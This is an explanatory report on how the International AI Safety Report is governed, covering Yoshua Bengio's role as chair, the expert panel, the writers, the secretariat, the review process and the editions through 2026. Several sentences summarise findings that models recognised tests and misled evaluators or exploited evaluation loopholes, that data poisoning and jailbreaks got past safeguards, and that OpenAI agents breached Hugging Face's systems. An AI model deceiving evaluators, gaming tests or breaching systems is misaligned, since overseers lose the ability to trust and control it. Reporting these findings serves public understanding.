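# Who runs the International AI Safety Report: chair, panel and secretariat

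## What the Report is and what it has published

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, their risks, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it since then. Between May 2024 and February 2026, his team published an interim report, two full editions and two shorter papers called Key Updates. The team summarises existing research and points out where it is limited, but does no experiments for the Report and recommends no policies.

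### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The parties were the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States.

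The countries at the summit agreed to support a British project. In the summit Chair's longer statement, also from the UK government, all the countries welcomed "the UK's initiative". A British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned Bengio, and the UK also undertook to set up the secretariat. The UK specified at the outset that the Report would synthesise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, inform policy without recommending any, and come out before the next summit.

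The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report and the final say on its scope, writers and wording. Countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who advise the Chair and comment on drafts. The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and chooses the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers and review their work. The secretariat handles administration. Most of its staff are at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests and studies advanced AI, and some are at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

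The name has changed twice. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the project began as the "State of Science" report. The interim edition was titled International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the first full edition, in January 2025, took the present name and kept the interim title as a subtitle. The subject also shifted slightly, from "frontier AI" in the mandate to "general-purpose AI" in everything since.

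### The publications

| Publication | Date | Summit that followed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 75 experts |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 96 experts |
| First Key Update: capabilities and risk implications | 15 October 2025 | none | 18 writers |
| Second Key Update: technical safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | none | 13 writers |
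| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 | over 100 experts |

The totals for the interim report and the two full editions include panel members and advisers, while those for the Key Updates include only the lead writers and the writing group.

**The interim report.** The 75 contributors agreed that capabilities were advancing rapidly by many metrics, but they agreed on little about what would come next. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reports that some thought a slowdown by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. According to the UK government's page for the report, they also disagreed about whether the field had made real progress on basic problems such as causal reasoning. They agreed more about safeguards, finding that several technical methods could reduce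 risk but all had limits, and that techniques for explaining why a model gives a particular output were severely limited. The report was new mostly because of who took part, since nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN had never before worked on a common account of the science.

**The first full report.** By January 2025 the OECD had joined the bodies that nominate panel members. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributors, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page rounds up to 100. The report found that models released since the interim report did markedly better on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also found that many companies were investing in AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include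 job losses and risks to privacy, copyright and the environment. It adds a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and sets out for policymakers where evidence is lacking.

The **First Key Update** was a much shorter paper about what had changed since January 2025. The main change was that developers had made their largest gains by training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when answering, whereas earlier gains had come mainly from building larger models. In July 2025, several models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems, the best systems solved almost none at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by the time of the update. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International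 AI Safety Report 2025*, compared these scores with much weaker results on realistic workplace tasks and noted that headline figures for jobs and wages had barely moved. They also reported a few studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the evaluators.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published six weeks later, covered what people were doing about the risks. It counted at least 12 companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework, more than double the number a year earlier. In these documents, developers describe the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models improve. The paper also found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to plant unwanted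 behaviour.

The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as nominating bodies. The United States, which had a nominee in 2025, is no longer on the list. This edition is the first to include forecasts, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which range from stagnation to acceleration. It also narrows the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do.

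One of the edition's more worrying findings was that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas.

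### Why an annual report was not enough

The first full report covers evidence collected up to 5 December 2024 and was published eight weeks later. In between, OpenAI released test results for its o3 model that were well above any the report covered, and Bengio had to address them in a late note.

The team introduced the Key Updates because, as Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes arriving within months and sometimes weeks. He and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, made the case at more length in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in the newsletter Transformer. They pointed to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, on which the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the beginning of 2025. They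 also worried that people get used to new capabilities so fast that what would have startled them a year earlier gets only a brief mention in a product announcement, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of the rate of change. On this view, an update is useful even to readers who follow the news, because it compares the present with a fixed earlier date.

The updates were meant to come out faster than the full Report while keeping its review process. They had the same panel and largely the same senior advisers, and each covered only part of the Report's subject. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press notice from November 2025, Bengio said the aim was to continually give decision-makers timely information ahead of the second edition.

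### One finding, ten months on

The Report's findings can age quickly. In the second edition, which used evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

Figures of this kind are based on the time horizon, and the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first time skilled people on a set of software tasks, then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%; a stricter version uses 80%. The First Key Update gave a 50% horizon of over two hours in 2025, up from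 18 minutes a year earlier. The second edition's figure of half an hour is shorter because it concerns tasks that agents complete reliably.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements on 20 February 2026, seventeen days after the second edition came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra did not take the number literally, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the stricter measure, METR put the best public models of February and March at about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The half-hour figure was therefore too low by a factor of about three within weeks of publication.

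The second edition's half-hour figure was well out of date by November 2026. METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on the 20th of that month. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, it is not directly comparable with the half hour, which is an 80% horizon. Metavert gives the 80% horizon as four to ten times shorter than the 50% one, so reliable performance would be at four to ten hours, or eight to twenty times the second edition's figure.

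At that doubling time, capability grows about tenfold in a year, so a number in an annual report is off by a factor of about ten when the next report comes out. Even in the two months between the last evidence and publication, it grows by a factor of about one and a half. A Key Update every four months would keep the error to a factor of about two.

Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans may be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The second edition's comparison, from under ten minutes to half an hour, falls largely within that range, so it probably overstated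 the progress of 2025, and the later gains were harder to achieve.

METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most work, and those in the main suite can be scored automatically. The November assessment included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated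 horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The second edition's half-hour figure is now badly out of date, but its qualifications still hold for late-2026 models. The edition referred to "some" tasks, called performance "jagged", and warned that test results tend to overstate practical usefulness.

### Since February 2026

There was no sign by early December 2026 of a third edition, a date for one, or a Key Update from 2026, though the Report's website may carry a recent notice that other sources have not mentioned. If there has been no update, the second edition has already gone longer without one than the first full report did.

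The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is a separate body that is easy to confuse with the International AI Safety Report because Bengio co-chairs it. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ahead of a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Its seven subject areas include human rights, agriculture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a much wider field than the International AI Safety Report covers, since it now keeps to emerging risks.

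## Choosing the Chair, the panel, the writers and the secretariat

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short document dated 1 February 2024 and known as the principles and procedures, sets out who appoints whom. According to a UK government press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the rules drew on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for the UN.

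The rules contain no procedure for choosing, renewing or removing the Chair, who holds the most powerful post. Their provisions on organisation apply only to the interim report and the January 2025 report, and the UK was supposed to review them before publishing anything further. In July 2025, with the second edition under way, the UK government's notice on the panel still provided the 2024 text and mentioned no revision.

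### The Chair

The UK's notice describes Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Both credentials presumably helped, because the project had to be credible to researchers and to governments as different as those of the United States and China.

The UK chose Bengio as Chair itself, though other countries later accepted the choice. The IPCC's member governments, however, elect its chair. According to the UK government's early 2025 page for the first full report, the UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found it a long-term international home, and Bengio would continue as Chair "for 2025". He was still Chair when the second edition came out in February 2026, but no public document seems to extend his term or set an end date.

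Bengio is a full professor at the Université de Montréal. In January 2025 he was also scientific director of Mila, the institute he founded, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). By the report's next edition, he had become Mila's scientific adviser and the scientific director of LawZero, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). LawZero is a nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

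Bengio also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's members on 4 February 2026, and they serve until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Report's second edition came out a day before the proposal, so Bengio finished it before his UN term began, but he would hold both posts while preparing a third.

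### An advocate in charge of a neutral review

The Report is not allowed to recommend policies, but its Chair does so in public. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio called on governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine and aviation, and to require liability insurance. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He also called for international agreements and described the dangers as "real and imminent".

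A government that dislikes such rules could suspect, without alleging bad faith, that the Chair reads the evidence with a conclusion in mind. Bengio's powers are wide enough that his view of which risks matter could shape an edition long before anyone argued over wording. LawZero also gives him a more ordinary interest, because the Report assesses technical approaches to safety and LawZero is developing one.

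The principles and procedures limit the Chair by requiring the Report to draw on experts with a breadth of views, explain where and why experts disagree, and be open about contributors' interests. The Report's contributors' pages, however, list only names and employers, with no declarations of funding or outside work. The Chair mostly applies these rules himself, which weakens them. The panel is a firmer check because he does not choose its members.

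Bengio sometimes makes clear when he is not speaking as Chair. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second edition, he said he was speaking as a researcher when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He did the same when he said he did not know whether researchers could solve the problem of aligning AI in time. But he did not make that distinction when he said that safeguards were falling behind and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". His Security Council speech does not mention the Report, though many diplomats would have known that he chaired it.

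The documents he signs with others are more cautious than what he says alone. Two days before the speech, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. The brief does not predict severe loss of control. The Report's second edition was similarly restrained about that risk.

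The choice of subjects is harder to defend. The second edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment but keeping misuse and loss of control, which Bengio warns about in his speeches. Bengio and colleagues attributed the change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN panel. Both reasons are reasonable, but the change brought the Report closer to the Chair's own concerns.

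### The Expert Advisory Panel

Each country decides whom to nominate. The nominees advise the Chair. Their role also includes sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's July 2025 list of members.

The interim report of May 2024 listed 32 panel nominees, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD gained a seat by January 2025, bringing the total to 33. The July 2025 list also had 33 seats, but Australia and the Philippines had not yet named their nominees. In February 2026 the panel was back to 32 because the United States no longer had a nominee.

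| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce | Saif Khan | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce | No nominee |
| United Kingdom | Angela McLean, Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the technology department | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO (national science agency) | Bronwyn Fox, University of New South Wales | Vacant | Liming Zhu, CSIRO |
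| OECD | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Total | 32 | 33 | 33, two of them vacant | 32 |

Warren, who replaced Khan, was a deputy general counsel, so a government lawyer held the American seat on a scientific panel for a time. The British seat went from the scientist who advises the whole government to the one who advises the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

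Fox kept Australia's seat when she left CSIRO for a university, but it later fell vacant. Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, had filled it by the Second Key Update in November 2025, according to the Australian government's page on that update.

These seats are exceptions, as most of the panel has stayed the same. Of the 32 people whom Bengio listed in May 2024, 25 were on the panel in February 2026, including Mary Kerema of Kenya, who had left and returned. Apart from Zhu, the newcomers since July 2025 were Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, who between them took the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines.

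The second edition describes its panel as nominees of "over 30 countries and international organisations". That figure includes the organisations; according to the abstract, 29 of the 32 nominating bodies are countries. The Second Key Update, ten weeks earlier, had 30 countries.

**Officials and scientists.** The name "Expert Advisory Panel" suggests a group of scientists, but most of the members are officials. The July 2025 list gives a job title for each of the 31 people then on the panel, and they divide up as follows:

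| Where the member worked in July 2025 | Members |
|---|---|
| Governments, state agencies and international organisations | 18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 |
| Bodies between government and research | 4 |
| Companies | 2 |

The officials range from Canada's chief science adviser to a project manager in the United Arab Emirates. The two members from companies are Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and José Ramón López Portillo, who runs the Mexican firm LobsterTel. Four members are hard to classify. The Dutch nominee is a research fellow at a council that advises the government, the Ukrainian chairs a national expert committee on AI, and the Indonesian and the Rwandan run centres that promote AI or other new technology. Even if all four count as scientists, officials hold 18 of the 31 seats.

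The list gives the South Korean nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, the Nigerian nominee's job title (technical adviser to a minister of communications), which looks like a copying error. The January 2025 report lists Lee in the engineering faculty of Seoul National University, so the table includes him among the academics.

An official on the panel can still bring in scientists. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of the Irish research funding agency, held Ireland's seat until after July 2025. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high': Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he described himself as a conduit to Irish AI experts and named three of them, at universities in Cork and Dublin. They pressed for the January 2025 report to cover the effects of AI on human rights. Ireland objected to earlier drafts on that ground, and the team addressed the objection in later versions. There is no record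 of whether other officials consulted as widely, and a country's contribution probably depends a good deal on whether its nominee consults experts.

### Whether the guest list is representative

The panel's countries are those that the UK invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, and a summit host picks guests with diplomacy in mind. Under the principles and procedures, the panel's membership should be reviewed after each AI Safety Summit. Summits in Seoul and Paris took place before the second edition, but no country has joined since May 2024.

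The list is broad in some respects. Its 29 countries have more than half of the world's population and include China and India. Until 2026 they also included the United States. Few other AI safety bodies have included both the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

The regional balance is poor, however. Nine of the 29 countries are in Europe, not counting Türkiye, and the EU also has a seat. Three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). Russia, Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa are absent. The UN Scientific Panel has members from all four, and at least eight of its 40 members come from Africa, going by the countries IISD lists. The UN also appoints individual experts after a worldwide selection, whereas governments send members to the Report's panel.

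How much this matters depends on the panel's purpose. The panel can provide scientific criticism without mirroring the world's population, and a well-chosen nominee from Singapore may contribute more than several mediocre ones. But it does less to give the Report international legitimacy, because most governments had no part in it, and a ministry in Cairo or Pretoria has little reason to regard the Report as partly its own.

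The writers are less representative than the panel. Only one of the employers listed by the second edition's writers, Concordia AI in Beijing, seems to be outside Europe and North America. Adding seats to the panel would not change that, because the Chair appoints the writers.

### The writers and senior advisers

Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera directed the writing of the interim report and the January 2025 report under Bengio. Mindermann, then at Mila, was the scientific lead and the contact for questions about the content. Privitera, of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, was the lead writer. The January 2025 report, the first full one, credits 96 experts: the Chair, the two leads, the 28 writers who worked with them, 33 panel members and 32 senior advisers.

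The second edition has two lead writers of equal rank: Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Below them are three chapter leads, Maksym Andriushchenko, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, then four core writers and a writing group of 24. The extra layers are probably there because two people could hardly supervise every section of a report with 33 writers.

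Mindermann and Privitera stayed on for a time. The First and Second Key Updates both list each of them in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". The second edition instead calls them Advisers to the Chair for its planning phase, from February to July 2025, and consultants after that. Most likely, they planned the second edition and handed that plan to the new leads in the summer of 2025.

Only 13 of the 33 other writers had worked on the January 2025 report. Those who did not return include Deborah Raji, known for her research on bias in AI systems, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that AI models consume. The second edition dropped both subjects. This may just be a sensible match between writers and scope, but it means that the Chair's decision about what to cover also changes which specialists work on the report.

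Senior advisers stay longer. Their number fell from 32 to 24 between the two full editions, but all of the 24 except Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University had served before. Governments have no say in choosing them. They include people who have warned of catastrophe, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only modest economic gains from AI.

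Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has been a senior adviser since the interim report. His colleague Sayash Kapoor has been one of the writers since January 2025. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, over decades, and that governments should not build policy around speculative catastrophes. Bengio appointed them both, although he plainly disagrees with much of that.

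Their presence is the best answer to the charge that the Chair gathers only people who think like him, but two sceptics cannot set the tone of a document with 33 writers. About a quarter of the second edition's writers work for organisations that specialise in advanced AI and its risks, such as Apollo Research, Forethought and SaferAI. The Report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so Narayanan's name on the list is evidence that he could object to a draft, but not that he agreed with the result.

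None of the second edition's writers or senior advisers listed an AI developer as their employer. Both earlier reports list Pascale Fung as a senior adviser, with a note that she contributed before joining Meta. The interim report has a similar note for Paul Christiano, who went to the US AI Safety Institute. The team seems to treat working for a developer or a government testing body as incompatible with advising, though the principles and procedures contain no such rule.

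### The secretariat

The secretariat's formal job is administration, but some of its tasks can influence the report's content. Staff recruit the writers and advise the Chair on whom to choose. They work with governments to form the panel, and they convene its meetings, collect its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. The Chair makes the decisions, often using information and advice from the secretariat.

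| Edition | Named staff at the UK institute | Named staff at Mila |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 9 | 5 |

The interim report named only one member of the secretariat, Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, alongside a "UK Government Secretariat" whose members it did not name. In January 2025 the secretariat had two members from Mila, Prud'homme and Jonathan Barry, and eight on the British side. A year later both Mila members were still there, as were three of the British eight: Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant.

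The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so most of the secretariat are British civil servants. The department commissioned the Report, and the department's chief scientific adviser sits on the panel. The Crown owns the copyright. In both the interim report and the January 2025 report, Bengio wrote that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and the government states on its page for the January 2025 report that there was no government influence over the content. There is no public evidence of British interference, but the UK has more opportunities to influence the Report than any other country, and outsiders largely have to trust it not to use them.

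Mila's larger share of the staff makes the secretariat less British, but Mila is Bengio's own institute, and one of its five secretariat members, Cassidy MacNeil, is the operations lead in his office. The growth at Mila therefore gives the Chair more support without giving the other countries on the panel a larger role. They agreed in early 2025 that the secretariat should eventually move to an international home, but a year later nine of its 14 named staff still worked for the UK government.

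## Drafting an edition and settling disagreements

Under the UK government's principles and procedures, the Chair makes the final decision at every stage of an edition. Governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts but have no vote, and no government has to approve the text before it is published.

### The review steps

Bengio presumably settled the second edition's scope during the planning phase, which ended in July 2025. More than 30 writers then drafted the chapters. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read early drafts, and the team then compiled a single draft for the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers, the lead writers and the Chair considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. The edition's acknowledgements list 71 informal reviewers as well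 as the organisations.

The panel is supposed to meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair running the meetings. For the interim report, the panel helped shape the scope and later commented on the full draft. The second edition describes a more limited role, saying that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Neither earlier edition has that wording beside its list of members. The disclaimer probably makes it easier for a government to keep a nominee on the panel, since nobody can take the nomination as support for regulation, but it also makes the findings easier to disown.

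Bengio deliberately excluded companies from reviewing the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan had nominated a member from Sony to the panel. For the full report, he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, on the grounds that companies had driven most recent advances and also did research on safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the British ministry expected the extra feedback to help the Report keep pace with the technology.

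| Edition | Companies thanked as reviewers | Civil society groups thanked |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | 4 |
| January 2025 | 14 | 19 |
| February 2026 | 18 | 30 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the January 2025 report but is not on the 2026 list, which seems to include no Chinese companies. That is a gap, because the 2026 edition has a section on open-weight models, where Chinese developers are especially strong. "Civil society" is a loose label here, since it includes the Royal Society, RAND and NASSCOM, which represents India's software industry.

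### Differing views

If panel members disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree can record their views in a footnote or an appendix, but writers and senior advisers do not have this right.

The report has to explain where experts disagree. This probably prevents many of these disputes, because the writers can often describe two positions without choosing between them, as the interim report did with the pace of progress. A panel member whose opinion already appears in the text as that of "some experts" has little need to record it in an appendix.

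Only one of the 32 panel members recorded a differing view in May 2024. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, found the tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did, which would weaken its effect on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to consider regulatory remedies alongside technical ones. He said the lack of attention to human rights assessments, carried out before developers build or release a system, was a significant omission.

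Bengio did not answer Seoighe directly. His Chair's note, which comes just before the objections, mentions neither Seoighe nor human rights. Bengio wrote that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, and that the short time available meant many issues were left out or covered only briefly. For the next report, he wanted a wider reading of the literature and plainer judgments about how convincing particular studies were. He also wanted more on the environment and on the "AI divide" that keeps people in some countries from sharing the benefits.

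The January 2025 report responded to some of the criticism. Its opening pages include a statement that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective in most applications, which the same part of the interim report lacked. The team also addressed the human rights objection, and Susan Leavy, one of the Irish academics whom Seoighe named to Silicon Republic, joined the project as a senior adviser. His printed dissent therefore seems to have served mainly as a request for changes to the next edition.

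Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its table of contents, though a dissent could still be in a footnote. A lack of printed dissent is weak evidence of consensus. The panel may have had no serious disagreements left by then, but most of its members are officials, who may well prefer raising a problem in a meeting to publishing a disagreement under their country's name.

It is also unclear whether members still had the right to publish a dissent in 2026. The dispute rules covered only the first two publications, and the UK government's notice contained no revised version as of July 2025. The second edition describes its review process on a single page that does not mention disputes. If the UK and Bengio agreed on new rules, they do not appear to have published them.

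### The late note on o3

Under the 2024 rules, the full report was due in the last quarter of that year. It came out 55 days after the writers stopped work and less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

When OpenAI released its o3 results during those 55 days, Bengio added a two-page note ahead of the key findings. Reopening the chapters would have required another round of review with the summit approaching, but specialists would have known that an unchanged report was out of date.

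In the note, Bengio admitted that he was among the experts who had recently thought o3's result on a test of abstract reasoning was out of reach. O3's results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits by giving a model more computing power for each problem, and that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He added that there was no public information about how o3 performed on real, open-ended tasks. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks.

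The note also discusses R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January, so Bengio was still working on the note in the month of publication. The panel must have had little time to comment, if it saw the note at all. The rules do not provide for late additions, though the Chair's authority over wording would cover them.

A separate note was probably the best option, because readers can tell it apart from the text that went through full review. But it also made Bengio's own view the report's most current statement on the pace of progress, a question on which the contributors disagreed.

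### Narrowing the scope in 2026

The second edition was limited to "emerging risks" partly because of consultation and a wish to complement the UN Scientific Panel. Bengio and colleagues also argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They cited the Bletchley Declaration, agreed by countries at the 2023 summit, which links frontier AI to particular risks from misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. The declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The second edition leaves those to other assessments, including the UN panel's, although the panel published nothing until five months later.

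The change removed the sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, which had taken up 29 of the roughly 95 pages on risks in the January 2025 report. The second edition, published a year later, lists these four in a footnote as examples of what it leaves out. The change also removed the sections on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies and the gap between countries in AI research, which together had filled another nine pages. Bengio had promised to say more about the environment, and the January 2025 report had given it 11 pages, compared with at most two in the interim report.

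"Emerging" is also a flexible category. The edition still covers job losses, scams and sexual deepfakes, though people can commit fraud or make such images without the most advanced models. Lead writer Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, discussed the scope on a podcast a week after publication. In the episode transcript, StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Clare calls the scope huge in one sense and quite narrow in another. Both writers acknowledge that the lack of a hard line between frontier systems and the rest created a constant dilemma in the writing.

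*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made a respectable case for a narrower report. Drawing on a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group, it argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous, comprehensive and politically acceptable everywhere. It proposed that independent scientists write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, while the UN produced a second report on a wider range of subjects through a slower process that closely involved governments. The January 2025 report lists a Claire Dennis among the secretariat's staff, so the team very probably knew of the proposal.

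According to the same paper, a narrow scope could frustrate countries more worried about missing out on AI than about its dangers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised a similar concern in a foreword to the second edition. He linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data, a subject close to that of one of the lost sections.

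Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised the previous edition, published in January 2025, for not discussing whether its list of risks was complete or explaining how the contributors had negotiated it. Dobbe works on system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. He argued that safety is a property of such a system and cannot be built into an AI model alone. On that view, separating "frontier" risks from their social setting could make the analysis worse, because the setting helps determine whether a model does harm.

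Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the second edition, so the team did not exclude him. The edition also gives reasons for its selection, which answers part of his objection. But in his foreword, Bengio refers only to "extensive consultation" and does not say whom he consulted, what alternatives he considered or who disagreed.

The change also fits badly with the 2024 principles, under which reports should aim to be comprehensive about the risks of the AI systems in scope. The Chair may choose the systems, but a report should then try to cover all their main risks. The second edition still covers general-purpose AI but deliberately leaves out some of its risks. Unlike the dispute rules, this principle was not limited to the first two publications. It is only an aim, so "breach" may be too strong, but the review that the rules required before any further edition would have been the right time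 to change it openly.

### Independence from companies and governments

All three editions state that the experts writing them had, as a group, full discretion over the content. This is slightly misleading, because the writers are free from outside instructions but the Chair can overrule them.

According to StationLM, Casper said on the podcast that writers had to take account of comments from some of the Report's own leaders and advisers but could reject those from industry or governments. One prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed. This suggests that companies had no veto, though it is one writer's account of a single refusal. To judge companies' influence, outsiders would also need to know which of their suggestions the writers accepted. The Report could publish the comments on its drafts with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does.

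Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they release than through their comments. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that developers hold much of the most current data on AI and that the interim report had no way to use confidential material. For the o3 note, Bengio had to reassess the pace of progress using early results that OpenAI had chosen to share, with no public evidence about the model's performance in practice. He would have faced the same limits if every company reviewer had been excluded.

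The evidence of British government influence is mixed. Crown ownership matters less than it may seem, because the Report is published under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it. The forewords are more awkward, because their contributors in each edition have included a British minister and a minister from the country hosting the next summit: South Korea, then France, then India. In the January 2025 report, the British and French ministers called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", which put a political message at the front of a scientific review. But ministers sign these pages, so readers can easily distinguish them from the findings.

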